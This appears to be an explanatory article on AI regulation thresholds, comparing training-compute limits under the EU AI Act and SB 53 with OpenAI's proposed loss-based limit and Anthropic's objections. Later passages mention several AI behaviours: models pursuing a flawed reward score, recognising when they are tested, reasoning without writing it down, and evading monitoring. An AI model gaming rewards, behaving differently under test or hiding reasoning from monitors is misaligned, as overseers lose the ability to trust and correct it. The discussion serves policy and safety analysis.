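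Lowering a training-compute threshold to allow for inference would bring in less expensive models. If inference can make up for a tenfold smaller training run, the EU would have to lower its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP to cover models with the same abilities. The lower threshold would include Olmo 3, which took 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain and cost $2.75 million to train. Details such as post-training can also decide whether a model crosses the current threshold. By the 6ND rule, pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold before post-training is added.

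Better training methods may be a larger problem for compute thresholds than inference scaling. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some of the most capable in the world, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a rule that covered only models above that level would have missed them. A more efficient training method improves a model on every task and for every user, while inference scaling improves its performance on selected tasks.

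Ord suggests several remedies. Regulators can test models with large inference budgets, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. A second, lower threshold could apply to models post-trained for heavy inference, though this would make the rules less clear. Regulators could also classify models by what they can do. The AI Act lets the EU's AI Office do this, but SB 53 does not allow it.

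None of these changes would cover models that a company keeps for its own use. Ord notes that the AI Act counts inference done during training towards its threshold but requires oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market. A company could therefore use a very capable model internally for months without triggering the oversight requirement. Ord suggests requiring companies to disclose their systems' current abilities and their plans to improve them.

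### A limit based on loss

OpenAI proposed a different measure in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on common limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing them is having a successor to current monitoring methods, which read a model's chain of thought.

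Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining, which lowers a model's loss (log-perplexity) whether the developer buys more chips or finds a better algorithm. A compute threshold captures only the chips. For this reason, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally and quoted by thezvi, preferred loss to compute alone.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, though he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI has an internal model at 0.732. OpenAI's models would enter that range in about two and a half months at the rate METR measured for 2026, or in about a year and a half at the earlier rate. Pachocki also thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, so a limit would have to come soon to have much effect.

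Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would miss whatever that stage adds. A limit of 0.89, for example, would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarizes further objections from Anthropic. A cap on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train.

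More reinforcement learning could make models less safe, because a model trained with a flawed reward may learn to pursue the score instead of the task. IT之家 reports that in Anthropic's tests, models built on larger pretrained models scored lower on misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A cap that kept pretraining small might therefore make models less safe. But these models differ in more than size, and Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them.

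Kaplan also concedes that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring the chain of thought reveals less of it. This supports Pachocki's concern.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves are comparable, so a common limit also needs a common unit. A limit of 0.70 would mean nothing at Anthropic, where losses on its own test are already below 0.23. Developers would have to test their models on the same secret text and report loss per byte. Regulators would also find loss harder to verify than compute, which they can estimate from the number of chips and the length of a run.

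The two companies disagree less than this exchange suggests. Pachocki includes "other measurements" in his proposal and acknowledges that loss leaves out the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. Kaplan would combine benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, and independent auditors working inside the companies. He also proposes a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to develop its successor. Benchmarks can detect gains from reinforcement learning and inference that loss misses, if evaluators allow a large enough token budget. But they become uninformative as models approach perfect scores, and they can't test for abilities nobody has thought of.
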